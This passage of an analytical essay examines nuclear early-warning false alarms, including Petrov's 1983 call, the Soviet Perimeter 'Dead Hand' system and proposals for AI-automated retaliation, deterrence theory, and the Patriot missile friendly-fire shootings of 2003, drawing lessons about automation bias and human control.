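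The absence of an alarm from a working sensor is also evidence. If the second sensor is working and reports nothing, the chance of an attack after one alarm falls from one in a thousand to about one in 100,000. The American officers were in roughly this position in 1979. Brown stressed that the satellites and radars were operating normally because the lack of an alarm from a broken sensor would not have been evidence.

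Independent sensors can't help when they correctly detect a launch but people misjudge its purpose. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and a threat assessment conference met because the possible paths of one seemed to include the United States. A radar can also misidentify a real object. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) describes a 4 a.m. call in October 1979, when one of three west coast radars reported "with high confidence" that a submarine missile would land off Oregon. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

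The false alarm rate depends on what counts as an alarm. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter that there had been seven since 1960. Hart and Goldwater count 147 conferences about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, or nearly two a week, besides 3,703 routine ones. None of the 147 involved an actual attack. Officers who dismiss alarms this often could come to dismiss them all. Brown was worried about this, and wrote in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) of making sure that repeated false alarms would not lead anyone to ignore a real one. This is the always/never dilemma again, since more sceptical officers make the system safer in peacetime but less likely to work in a war.

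The calculation also changes in a crisis. If tension between the two countries raises the hourly chance of an attack from one in a million to one in a thousand, a single alarm from the same sensor means about a 50% chance of attack instead of 0.1%. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, warned that officials might have launched bombers or done worse if the American alarms had come at a time of serious tension with Moscow. Even careful officials could have done so, because the same evidence would have made a real attack more probable.

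### September 1983: five missiles

The Soviet case is less well documented, and much of the account rests on interviews Stanislav Petrov gave years later. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov was the duty officer in charge of the bunker outside Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early warning satellites. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) recounts that the satellites reported one American missile, then another, until there were five. Petrov told the Russian news agency TASS that it took two minutes to call headquarters and report a computer failure. The usual explanation for the alarm is that the satellites mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for the heat of missile engines.

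Petrov had learned in training to expect an American first strike of hundreds of missiles, so a warning of only five made little sense. The lack of confirmation from ground radar seems to have added to his doubt, although radars normally detect a missile some minutes after satellites do, so the lack of confirmation would have meant little that early. Petrov's reasons are also uncertain because his accounts differed. The PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) notes that he said in some interviews that the rules forbade using information from the operators who watched the satellite images, and in others that their failure to see a launch helped him decide.

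The EA Forum, a website of the effective altruism movement, says in its entry on Petrov that his decision likely avoided a large-scale nuclear war, and Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) says that the United States and the Soviet Union "narrowly avoided" one. The PIR Center article, by a graduate of the center's internship programme, calls the episode routine. It relies heavily on one retired general, Vasily Lata, and is openly hostile to the Western press, but its main points, which concern procedure, are harder to dismiss. It says that the satellites were still on trial and not yet part of the system that controlled Soviet forces, and that Petrov's job was to report to a higher warning centre, which would check the alarm against other sensors before anything reached the political leadership.

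Soviet nuclear strategy also makes an immediate launch unlikely. The United States had plans to launch while enemy missiles were in flight, but the Soviet Union had built its forces mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards. (The fear that no leader would survive to give the order led to Perimeter, a partly automatic retaliation system.) At least three levels of command stood above the satellite operators. If all of them had believed the alarm, the General Staff would probably have issued a preliminary command to prepare the forces to retaliate, then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

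So Petrov probably did not prevent a launch that was minutes away, but his decision still mattered. Nobody knows how the higher commands would have reacted if he had confirmed the attack, and he could not have known at the time. A preliminary command would also have removed one of the steps between a false alarm and a war, when an accident or a second error could have done much more harm than usual.

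### What one officer's doubt can prove

People often cite Petrov as a reason to keep humans in the loop. Podvig agrees that humans are vital there but thinks people overestimate them. He adds that an operator who can't see that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles won't be much help. Inferring a false alarm from so few missiles was good reasoning. Suppose a real attack would begin with only a handful of missiles one time in a hundred, while a faulty system would show a handful half the time. Seeing five missiles would then lower the odds of an attack, relative to a fault, by a factor of 50.

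But Petrov's reasoning worked because the fault happened to show only a few missiles. If the satellites had shown hundreds, as NORAD's screens did in 1979, the rule he used to doubt the alarm would have given him reason to believe it. An enemy who knew the rule could also exploit it by starting with a few missiles aimed at the leadership.

One correct call is weak evidence about officers in general. If careful officers reject 90% of false alarms and credulous ones reject 50%, a single rejection multiplies the odds that an officer is careful by only 1.8. The story is also famous because it turned out well. If another officer had confirmed a false alarm and a general had quietly overruled him, the public might never have heard about the incident.

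A more serious problem with the record is that every one of these alarms, American and Soviet, was false, so an officer who rejected them all without looking at the screen would have been right every time. The incidents are fairly good evidence that trained people with access to raw sensor data can recognise a false attack in peacetime, but no evidence that the same people would recognise a real attack, or that they would do as well with only the computer's conclusion to go on. Podvig asks what would have happened in June 1980 if an AI system had generated a polished assessment instead of a string of odd numbers. SAC could still have called NORAD, but the call would have been little use if nobody at NORAD knew how the system had reached its answer.

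### Repairs between alarms

The warning systems could be improved after a false alarm. Before November 1979, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for tests, but the request had failed for lack of money. After the false alarm that month, it got a separate test facility, which cost $16 million and began operating in September 1980. Hartinger (1980), writing as NORAD's commander, reported that four months of investigation had not reproduced the exact failure or established whether a person or a computer had caused it. Moving the tests to another building dealt with the problem anyway, because exercise data could no longer leak into the live system. NORAD had learned some lessons before the facility opened, and it did not launch its fighters during the false alarms of June 1980.

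The June alarms led to changes at several points between the sensors and the bombers:

- NORAD switched to a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software, so that the same fault could not follow it.
- Engineers changed the test messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings with the numbers left at zero, and added checks that an outgoing message matched the data behind it.
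- A new display let NORAD's officers see what they were sending to the other posts.
- SAC's duty officer, who had been under instructions to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data first in most conditions.
- The command posts kept a telephone line open at all times, so that a person could overrule a false display quickly.

The first attempted repair had failed on 6 June, and the only consequence was another 17 minutes of alert. GAO found in 1985 that NORAD's false events had continued despite the later repairs, and Brown had already warned Carter to expect another alarm from some unrelated fault. Much less is public about what the Soviet Union fixed after 1983, beyond a report that the defence minister spoke sternly to the satellite system's chief designer.

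Engineers could learn from each of these failures because a false warning is reversible as long as someone checks it before acting. The decision to launch comes after that check. None of the alarms reached a missile attack conference, so none tested how a president would respond to an attack that the officers believed was real. There were therefore no mistakes at that stage for anyone to correct.

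## The Soviet Perimeter system and the appeal of automatic retaliation

Waiting to see whether missiles land makes sense only if a country can still retaliate afterwards, and some Soviet specialists doubted that theirs could. A. S. Kalashnikov, a missile tester who sat on a defence ministry technical committee, calculated that the Soviet Union could launch only 2% of its missiles after an all-out nuclear strike. In an interview in The Black Vault's *The Crowded Path to Unlimited Soviet Arsenals*, he blamed communications. Only about 2% of even the surviving silos could fire, he said, because the command system was too weak. One military cable linked Moscow with the Far East. Two research institutes also gave low estimates, of 6% and 10%.

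The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote a book on the subject, told Daily Kos (2009) that in the late 1970s Soviet leaders also began to fear "decapitation", an attack that would kill them before they could order a reply. NATO was then preparing to put American Pershing II missiles in Europe. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a Pentagon study that drew on interviews with former Soviet officials, records one adviser's view that the Pershings could only have been meant for the leadership in Moscow, since they could not reach most Soviet missiles.

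The Soviet response was Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. It is the best-known example of a fail-deadly design, in which a lost signal or a destroyed command leads to retaliation. Engineers usually aim for a fail-safe design, in which a fault or lost signal leads to no action. But a fail-safe nuclear launch system gives an enemy a reason to attack the command centres first, and Perimeter was meant to remove that reason.

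### How Perimeter is said to work

Russia has published almost nothing about how the system operates. Former officials, analysts and journalists describe roughly this sequence:

1. In a crisis, the leaders switch the system on. Rijmenants (2010), summarising an account by the party adviser Vitalii Kataev, describes this as unblocking a no-fire mechanism.
2. Sensors monitor Soviet territory for the flash, ground shock, radiation and air pressure of a nuclear explosion.
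3. If the sensors detect one, the system checks whether its communications link to the leadership still works.
4. If the link is dead, authority to launch passes to duty officers in a protected bunker, which Hoffman describes as a buried globe.
5. The officers launch command rockets. These carry radio transmitters, and in flight they send launch orders to the surviving missiles.

The rockets solve Kalashnikov's problem because they transmit from high above the country and do not need cables. One retired general said that their silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, compared with a little over 100 for ordinary missile silos. Ryabikhin (2019) adds in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* that the rockets can also pass orders to submarines.

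In this version, the leaders give conditional consent in advance, and a few junior officers make the final decision. Those officers would know that their sensors had registered an explosion and that nobody was answering, but probably little else.

### What the witnesses disagree about

The main dispute is whether a machine ever replaced the officers in the fourth step. In December 1992, Varfolomei Korobushin, the retired general who described the silos, told the Pentagon's interviewer that a system in place would launch all the remaining missiles without anyone pushing a button, even if every leader and command centre were gone. Korobushin had been responsible for control systems in the Soviet missile forces, so he was in a position to know. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake could trigger the system, he replied that it was switched off and that the leaders would activate it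 only during a crisis.

Nine months later, the missile engineer Viktor Surikov gave Hines and colleagues a different account. He said that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger, and that his institute's director and a senior party official had approved it. Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it, and the trigger "was never realized". According to Surikov, Akhromeev acted on the advice of Korobushin, who later told the Americans that the trigger existed.

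Other witnesses also disagree about whether the Soviets deployed an automatic trigger. In Burr and Savranskaya (2009), *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, General Danilevich of the General Staff said the Soviets had explored automatic systems but halted the work because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Several other interviewees said the automatic trigger was deployed for use in crises. Hoffman's account is closer to Danilevich's. He says planners wanted full automation but dropped it as too risky and kept the duty officers. A 2012 obituary in West Hawaii Today of Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on Perimeter, calls the system "partially automatic" and says it went on combat duty in 1985. Ryabikhin, citing the Russian defence ministry's website, gives 1986.

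Most of these accounts are consistent if the command rockets entered service but people still controlled the final step. Korobushin's interview is the main exception, and there are reasons to give it less weight. It survives only as a summary written from notes, and a retired general talking to the Pentagon has some incentive to make Soviet retaliation sound certain. But Danilevich and Surikov were also recalling secret work years later, and no outsider can check any of the three accounts.

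Less is known about the current system. Ryabikhin reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was still in service. He also mentions unconfirmed claims that it now relies on artificial intelligence software, but treats its real capabilities as unknown.

Perimeter's forty years without an accidental launch are weak evidence that it is safe. If Korobushin was right that the system is normally off, there may have been little or no time in which an accidental launch was possible.

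### Room to wait

The best argument for Perimeter is that it could make leaders more patient. A leader who has only about ten minutes to decide, and believes the missiles will be useless after that, has a strong reason to launch on a doubtful warning. If the leader is confident that retaliation will happen even after their own death, they can wait for the first explosion and so avoid launching on a false alarm.

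A simple calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose a leader thinks that failing to answer a real attack would be as bad as starting a war by mistake, and assigns a loss of 100 to each. Let p be the chance that the warning is real, and r the chance that the country will still retaliate if the leader waits. Launching now has an expected loss of 100(1 − p), while waiting has an expected loss of 100p(1 − r). Launching is better only when

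p > 1 / (2 − r).

If r, the chance of retaliating after waiting out a real attack, is 2%, the leader should launch once the chance that the attack is real passes about 51%. If a system like Perimeter raises r to 90%, that threshold rises to about 91%. An alarm with a 50% chance of being real would therefore bring the leader within about one percentage point of launching in the first case, but leave a margin of about 41 points in the second. If retaliation were certain, launching on warning would never be the better choice.

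This is a serious argument, and it depends on r, however a country achieves it. Submarines can do the same job. In an interview posted by the National Security Archive, Danilevich says that Soviet doctrine came to treat missile submarines as the reserve that would survive a first strike, and that commanders could assign their targets remotely. But Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and so easier to find. Submarines also need an order to launch, which a country can provide without a machine by pre-delegating launch authority to commanders.

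There is little evidence that Perimeter made Soviet leaders more patient. Korobushin said the command system was built to launch missiles after detecting an attack but before the first impact. By his figures, radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before impact and a launch order would reach every site in 13 seconds, which left the leaders more than ten minutes to decide. This conflicts with accounts in which the Soviet Union planned to wait for explosions before launching. Surikov said the basic Soviet posture was to strike first, because well-informed officials did not trust their forces to survive an attack. If either man was right, Perimeter may have been only a backup for leaders who intended to launch much earlier.

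### Proposals for an American version

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American writers on deterrence, argued in 2019 that the United States may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarises their reasoning. In their view, hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave a president less and less time to respond. A first strike could therefore cripple the American command system before anyone ordered retaliation, and an enemy who expected this would be more tempted to strike. An automated system would remove the temptation by guaranteeing retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin argued in a later article, noted in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), that America needs a dead hand more than ever.

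Shorter missile flight times leave less time to decide, which could justify two different kinds of automated system. One would launch quickly when sensors indicated incoming missiles, so a false alarm could trigger a launch. The other would wait for explosions and a loss of contact, as Perimeter reportedly does. This second system does not need to act quickly, so shorter flight times are a reason to build it only if they also threaten the forces or communications needed for retaliation.

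*A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) predicts that automation will appeal most to countries that fear losing their ability to strike back. That description fits the Soviet Union, as Kalashnikov's calculation describes it, better than the United States. Danilevich estimated that about 60% of American nuclear strength was on submarines, twice the Soviet share. Lowther and McGiffin could fairly reply that hidden submarines are no use if nobody is left to give them orders. But the US government could address that problem by improving communications and protecting the president's successors, without giving a machine the decision to retaliate.

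Schwartz and Horowitz collect several other objections:

- Automated systems fail in use. Faulty flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX caused fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.
- Engineers have almost no real data on nuclear war with which to train or check such a system. This does not improve as AI models become more capable, since no model can learn from wars that have not happened.
- People can build their own fears into a machine. Soviet officials used a computer program, VRYAN, to estimate the risk of an American first strike, but gave it mostly data that fitted what they already believed. Its output contributed to the war scare of 1983.
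- Operators may defer to the machine, a tendency known as automation bias. The next officer in Petrov's position might simply believe the screen.
- Machines can act before anyone notices a mistake. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but a city would not.
- An enemy could hack the system, either to disable it or to set it off. In one scenario of a wargame experiment by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, between 11% and 21% of the groups that could hack their opponent's nuclear command system chose to launch a nuclear attack.

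Even people who want more AI in nuclear operations tend to reject automatic launch. Schwartz and Horowitz quote Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who see benefits for stability in using AI in many parts of the nuclear mission but write that "we cannot outsource nuclear decision-making". Lowther and McGiffin are in a small minority. Most objections to their proposal, though, concern whether the machine would work properly, and do not answer their central claim that guaranteed retaliation deters better than possible retaliation.

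### Why giving up a choice can help

The economist Thomas Schelling explained why automatic retaliation might appeal to a country. Some threats would do so much harm to the country carrying them out that nobody believes them. Suppose country A can attack country B. If A attacks and B does not retaliate, A gains 10 and B loses 60. If B retaliates, the war goes on and each loses 100. Once A has attacked, B does better by giving in. A can predict this by backward induction, so it ignores B's threats and attacks.

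Now suppose that a machine will retaliate after an attack, whatever B's leaders want by then. A would lose 100 by attacking, so it doesn't attack, and B loses nothing. B is better off because it has one option fewer. In most systems, the lack of a second round is a weakness that designers try to make up for, but here it is the purpose of the design. If B's leaders could decide again after the attack, they would back down, and A would know that in advance.

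Schelling's best-known illustration is the game of chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. The trick fails if the other driver does not see it, and if both drivers do it at the same moment, they both die.

Schelling also described a weaker threat that "leaves something to chance". Two climbers are tied together, and one wants something from the other. A threat to jump is hard to believe, since both would die. But the first climber can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, and the other may give in to avoid an accident. A nuclear state does something similar when it puts its forces on high alert, and the threat works partly because the alert carries some risk of accidental war.

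### When a commitment fails

A does not need to be sure that B will retaliate. If A puts the chance of retaliation at q, it expects to lose by attacking when 100q is greater than 10(1 − q), which happens when q is above 1/11, or about 9%. A can base this estimate only on what it knows, so if B builds the machine in secret, the estimate doesn't change and A attacks. The machine then retaliates and both countries lose 100, which leaves B worse off than if it had not built the machine.

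Perimeter was top secret for years, and it could not have deterred anyone before outsiders had heard of it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from the scene in the film *Dr. Strangelove* that makes this point. When Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, described the system publicly in 1993, other specialists thought his account was unlikely but possible, according to The Independent. Even that could be enough to deter an attack in the example, where A holds back at any probability above 9%. The earlier secrecy makes more sense if Perimeter's main purpose was to reassure the Soviet leaders themselves.

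Publicity doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a country gains from claiming to have an automatic system whether or not it has one, so the claim is weak evidence. Rivals cannot easily inspect the software, and they may doubt that the leaders would switch it on. If A thinks there is a 20% chance that the system exists and is on, and a 40% chance that it would then work, A puts the chance of retaliation at 8%, which is slightly too low to deter it.

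Every safety feature adds to these doubts, because a switch, an override or an officer in a bunker gives B another way to back down. Still, B can probably include some of them and deter A. If A is sure that the system exists but thinks that the officers would refuse to launch half the time, q is still 50%, far above the threshold. If the officers would also refuse half of the mistaken launches, keeping them would halve the risk of accidental war and barely weaken deterrence. This is a good argument for a partly automatic system over a fully automatic one, and the Soviet planners in Hoffman's account seem to have reached the same conclusion.

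A false trigger is the most serious problem. Suppose that without the machine A would attack in one crisis out of a hundred. Preventing those attacks reduces B's average loss per crisis by 0.6. If the machine has a chance f of launching by mistake, it adds 100f to that average, so B gains only when f is below 0.6%. Counting A's losses as well lowers the limit to 0.25%. B would have to be confident of meeting that limit without having run the system in a real nuclear crisis.

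Perimeter's separate conditions provide less protection than they seem to. A mistaken launch requires the sensors to register an explosion and the link to the leadership to fail, but a single nuclear explosion in Moscow, from an accident or one stray missile, could cause both. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warns that a fully integrated system like this could turn one accident into a nuclear holocaust. Keeping the system off in peacetime helps, but it would be on in a crisis, when damaged communications and accidents with weapons are more likely.

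Nobody could call the launch back. The design treats silence from the leaders as evidence that they are dead. If they were alive but cut off, they could not stop a retaliation they knew was a mistake. A human leader who has threatened war can back down in light of new evidence. B gave up that ability so that its threat would be believed, and therefore cannot back down if the threat turns out to rest on an error.

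### Testing automated threats on voters and MPs

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a threat more believable, using an offensive threat, which is a harder case than a promise to retaliate. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, but does not mention nuclear weapons. Participants estimated how likely Russia would be to use nuclear weapons if NATO ignored the warning, and said whether Britain should take part in such an attack.

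They then read a second version with an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries. Some read that Putin would make the final decision, and others that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and the second group also read that the AI system was on.

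The first study, in September 2023, used 800 UK citizens, and about half of them saw each version. The second, in February 2024, used about 1,060. It dropped a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, which made the two versions more alike. The third, in October 2024, used 117 Members of Parliament, who saw both versions in random order. The table shows the effect of automating an explicit threat.

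| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No clear difference (0.56 points higher) |
| Opposition to crossing the line | Higher | Higher, but not statistically significant | Higher |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (1.61 points higher) |

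In the first study, 20% of people strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when Putin kept control. Among MPs, support for crossing it was about 9 percentage points lower under the automated threat, even though they did not find that threat more credible. They put the chance of nuclear use at 39.1% with automation and 38.5% without it.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when they could not reason or bargain with the decision-maker, and so preferred the safer choice. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for voters. Both explanations differ somewhat from Schelling's, in which the target backs down because retaliation has become more certain.

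Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence for automation "somewhat inconsistent", which seems fair. Making the threat explicit had a more reliable effect than automating it. In the first study, an explicit threat, automated or not, raised the share of people who thought nuclear use more likely than not to 56%, from 35% after the vague warning, and lowered support for crossing the line from 54% to 45%. Among MPs, an explicit threat under Putin's control raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 3.62 points, and automation added almost nothing.

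Participants in the scenario also learned from their own side's intelligence agencies that the threat was genuine. A real government would probably have to guess, and that doubt would weaken the threat. The results are also weak evidence about whether Perimeter deters a nuclear attack, because most people already expect a country to retaliate after one.

Explicit threats also worked against the side making them. In the public studies, they made people see Russia as more dangerous, support more military spending and become less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons. In the first study, automation did not add significantly to these effects, perhaps because opinions of Russia were already so low that they could hardly fall further.

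Members of the public clearly thought that automation made an accident more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that the perceived risk might discourage leaders from building such a system, but that a leader who wants to frighten an opponent may welcome it. MPs put the risk of an accidental launch at 28.2% with automation and 26.3% without. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may have more faith than the public that a country would test such a system properly before switching it on.

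## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

Testing an automated weapon makes it safer only if somebody acts on the results. In the years before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, soldiers testing the US Army's Patriot air defence system repeatedly targeted friendly aircraft. During the invasion, Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets, killing three airmen. A Patriot missile does far less damage than a nuclear one, but these shootings are better evidence about automation than anything known about Perimeter. This is because the Army had used Patriot in two wars and investigators could study what went wrong.

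### Two ways to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, and it reports to a battalion headquarters that coordinates several batteries. The computer classifies an object by how it flies and by whether it answers a coded radio query from the identification friend or foe (IFF) system. The computer's conclusions appear as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review, and the crew does not see the object itself.

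*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes for operating the Patriot. In semi-automatic mode, the system can't fire until an operator authorises the shot (a human in the loop). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (a human on the loop). The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, says that automatic mode gives operators few ways to influence an engagement. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely, so when it entered service in 1984 the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too quickly for a person to control each step of the response.

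### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming directly towards them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. The crew fired in self-defence, and their missile instantly killed the two airmen aboard the Tornado.

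The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, identifies several causes. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and the Tornado's descent met them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was in the air.

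According to the inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) gives less than 10 seconds, which may refer to a different part of the engagement. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they followed the rules. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence.

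The missile was unlikely to be a real anti-radiation missile. Those are usually fired from aircraft, and the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. The crew could not have been sure that none would fly a few days into the invasion, but the people who set the computer's criteria could have given more weight to what Iraq was likely to fire.

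### The F/A-18

Commanders responded by keeping the batteries' launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready, which gave commanders time to check again. On 25 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile without hurting anyone.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) recounts the official findings. On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier when a Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile. The battalion's command centre accepted the report. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that it was itself a target. The agreement made the operators at both batteries and the command centre more confident.

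There was no Iraqi missile. Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference, and Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that Patriot radars could produce such tracks when they were close together and following the same aircraft. The two batteries' reports were therefore probably no more independent than the command posts' displays in June 1980, so the second report was much weaker confirmation than the operators thought.

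The accounts differ on what happened next. The Washington Post says that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, the officer in charge said "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found the F/A-18 and killed White. If Hawley is right, the precaution taken after the first shooting contributed to the second, because it meant that an order to prepare the launchers caused one to fire.

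### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, called Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Over 30 days, batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, hitting eight and probably the ninth. But coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights in the same period, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged.

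With so many friendly aircraft and so few real targets, even a tiny error rate produces a large share of mistaken shots. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500, but those two made up 18% of the 11 engagements. Ding gives 25% because he counts the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot did not fire. With only nine real targets, limiting mistaken engagements to 1% of the total would have required an error rate of about one in 450,000 flights.

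The Army had designed Patriot's largely automatic procedures for heavy missile attacks. Suppose that 1,000 enemy missiles arrive while friendly aircraft make 1,000 flights, and that batteries engage every missile and mistakenly shoot down friendly aircraft at the same rate per flight as in Iraq. On average, they would shoot down 0.05 friendly aircraft, and only about one engagement in 20,000 would be a mistake. The same weapon could therefore look excellent or alarming depending on the numbers of enemy missiles and friendly aircraft in the sky.

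The average risk of one in 20,500 also hides differences between aircraft. A jet whose IFF worked was probably much safer than that, and one that could not answer the query was in far more danger. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed "very poorly", so the Tornado's failure to reply was probably weaker evidence that it was an enemy than the Patriot crew had reason to think.

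### Automation bias and calibrated trust

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine, can lead people to follow the machine even when other information contradicts it. It can make operators stop checking the machine or act on a bad recommendation. Hawley's 2007 report found both problems in Patriot units. The general who commissioned the work had complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation".

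It is less clear that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado showed a bias in the psychological sense. They were doing what the Army had taught them, and they had little information that contradicted the computer. Better judgement might have helped, but they would also have needed more information to base it on. Hawley also warns against blaming operators too much, and traces the errors to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

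The alternative to automation bias is calibrated trust, or trust that matches the system's actual reliability. Distrusting everything would also have been miscalibrated. It would have worked for the false alarms of 1979 to 1983, but a Patriot crew that rejected every target in Iraq would have spared two aircraft and let nine missiles through.

Crews also have to calibrate their trust to the specific situation. In Iraq, Patriots engaged ten objects as ballistic missiles, and nine of them were. The only object they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case is too few to estimate an error rate, but it shows why success against ballistic missiles was a poor reason to trust the anti-radiation missile label. Hawley argues that crews have to learn through experience when to trust the system and when to look more closely.

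In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how knowledge of AI affects people's reliance on it in national security decisions. Their preregistered experiment used a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants did an identification task with a human or AI decision aid, which the researchers described as either highly competent or less competent.

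Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to using it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how the aid's competence was described.

This fits the Patriot case fairly well, since crews who know how to operate a system but not how it fails may be the most likely to over-trust it. But participants already had their knowledge of AI before the experiment, so it does not show that teaching people more would correct the bias. They were also members of the public, and none had to decide within a minute whether a missile threatened their lives.

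Requiring only that a human be present does little to help. Hawley says that US rules required "positive human control" of such weapons for roughly 20 years without clearly defining it, and that officials often treated having someone at the controls as enough. Government pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear launch could have the same weakness.

### Warnings before the war

The Army had several chances to learn about these problems before anyone died in 2003:

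- **1991:** Hawley recalls anecdotal reports from the Gulf War of crews nearly firing on friendly aircraft in automatic mode. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* describes a "flurry" of false Patriot targets early in that war.
- **1992:** Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automation in air defence and urged Patriot's developers and trainers to be cautious with automatic mode, but "got nowhere". An investigator who read the paper after the 2003 shootings told Hawley that it had predicted everything that happened.
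- **1996:** A Pentagon report, quoted by CBS News, said that Patriot had shown "very high 'fratricide' levels" in the early 1990s, meaning that it often targeted its own side in tests.
- **1997, 2000 and 2002:** Patriots with simulated missiles had more friendly-fire problems in exercises.

Ding cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who writes that operational tests had revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, the error that killed the Tornado's crew. The Army neither corrected the fault nor told operators about it in training. The Defense Science Board was also "puzzled" that IFF failures in many exercises had never led to a robust fix.

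Part of the explanation is that Patriot seemed to have done well in 1991. Hawley says the Army's pride in the system led to complacency, and that it then reduced the training and experience of its crews. Yet in that war a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. This was the system's most serious failure of the war, and it should have been a warning. The battery's software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but they had not made it a priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running for so long.

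### What the Army could still correct

Nobody could undo the three deaths Patriot caused, but the system could still be fixed. Of the four questions about what repetition provides, Patriot does badly only on whether its effects can be undone. Crews fire it many times, people survive to investigate, and soldiers can practice with simulated missiles.

The quickest correction came after a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, when the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again in that war. The restriction was safe partly because Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles that the batteries needed to stop. If it had, approval would often have come too late. Still, commanders could restrict the weapon after two mistakes and carry on with the war, while a government whose automated system had launched nuclear missiles by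 mistake might never get the chance to restrict it.

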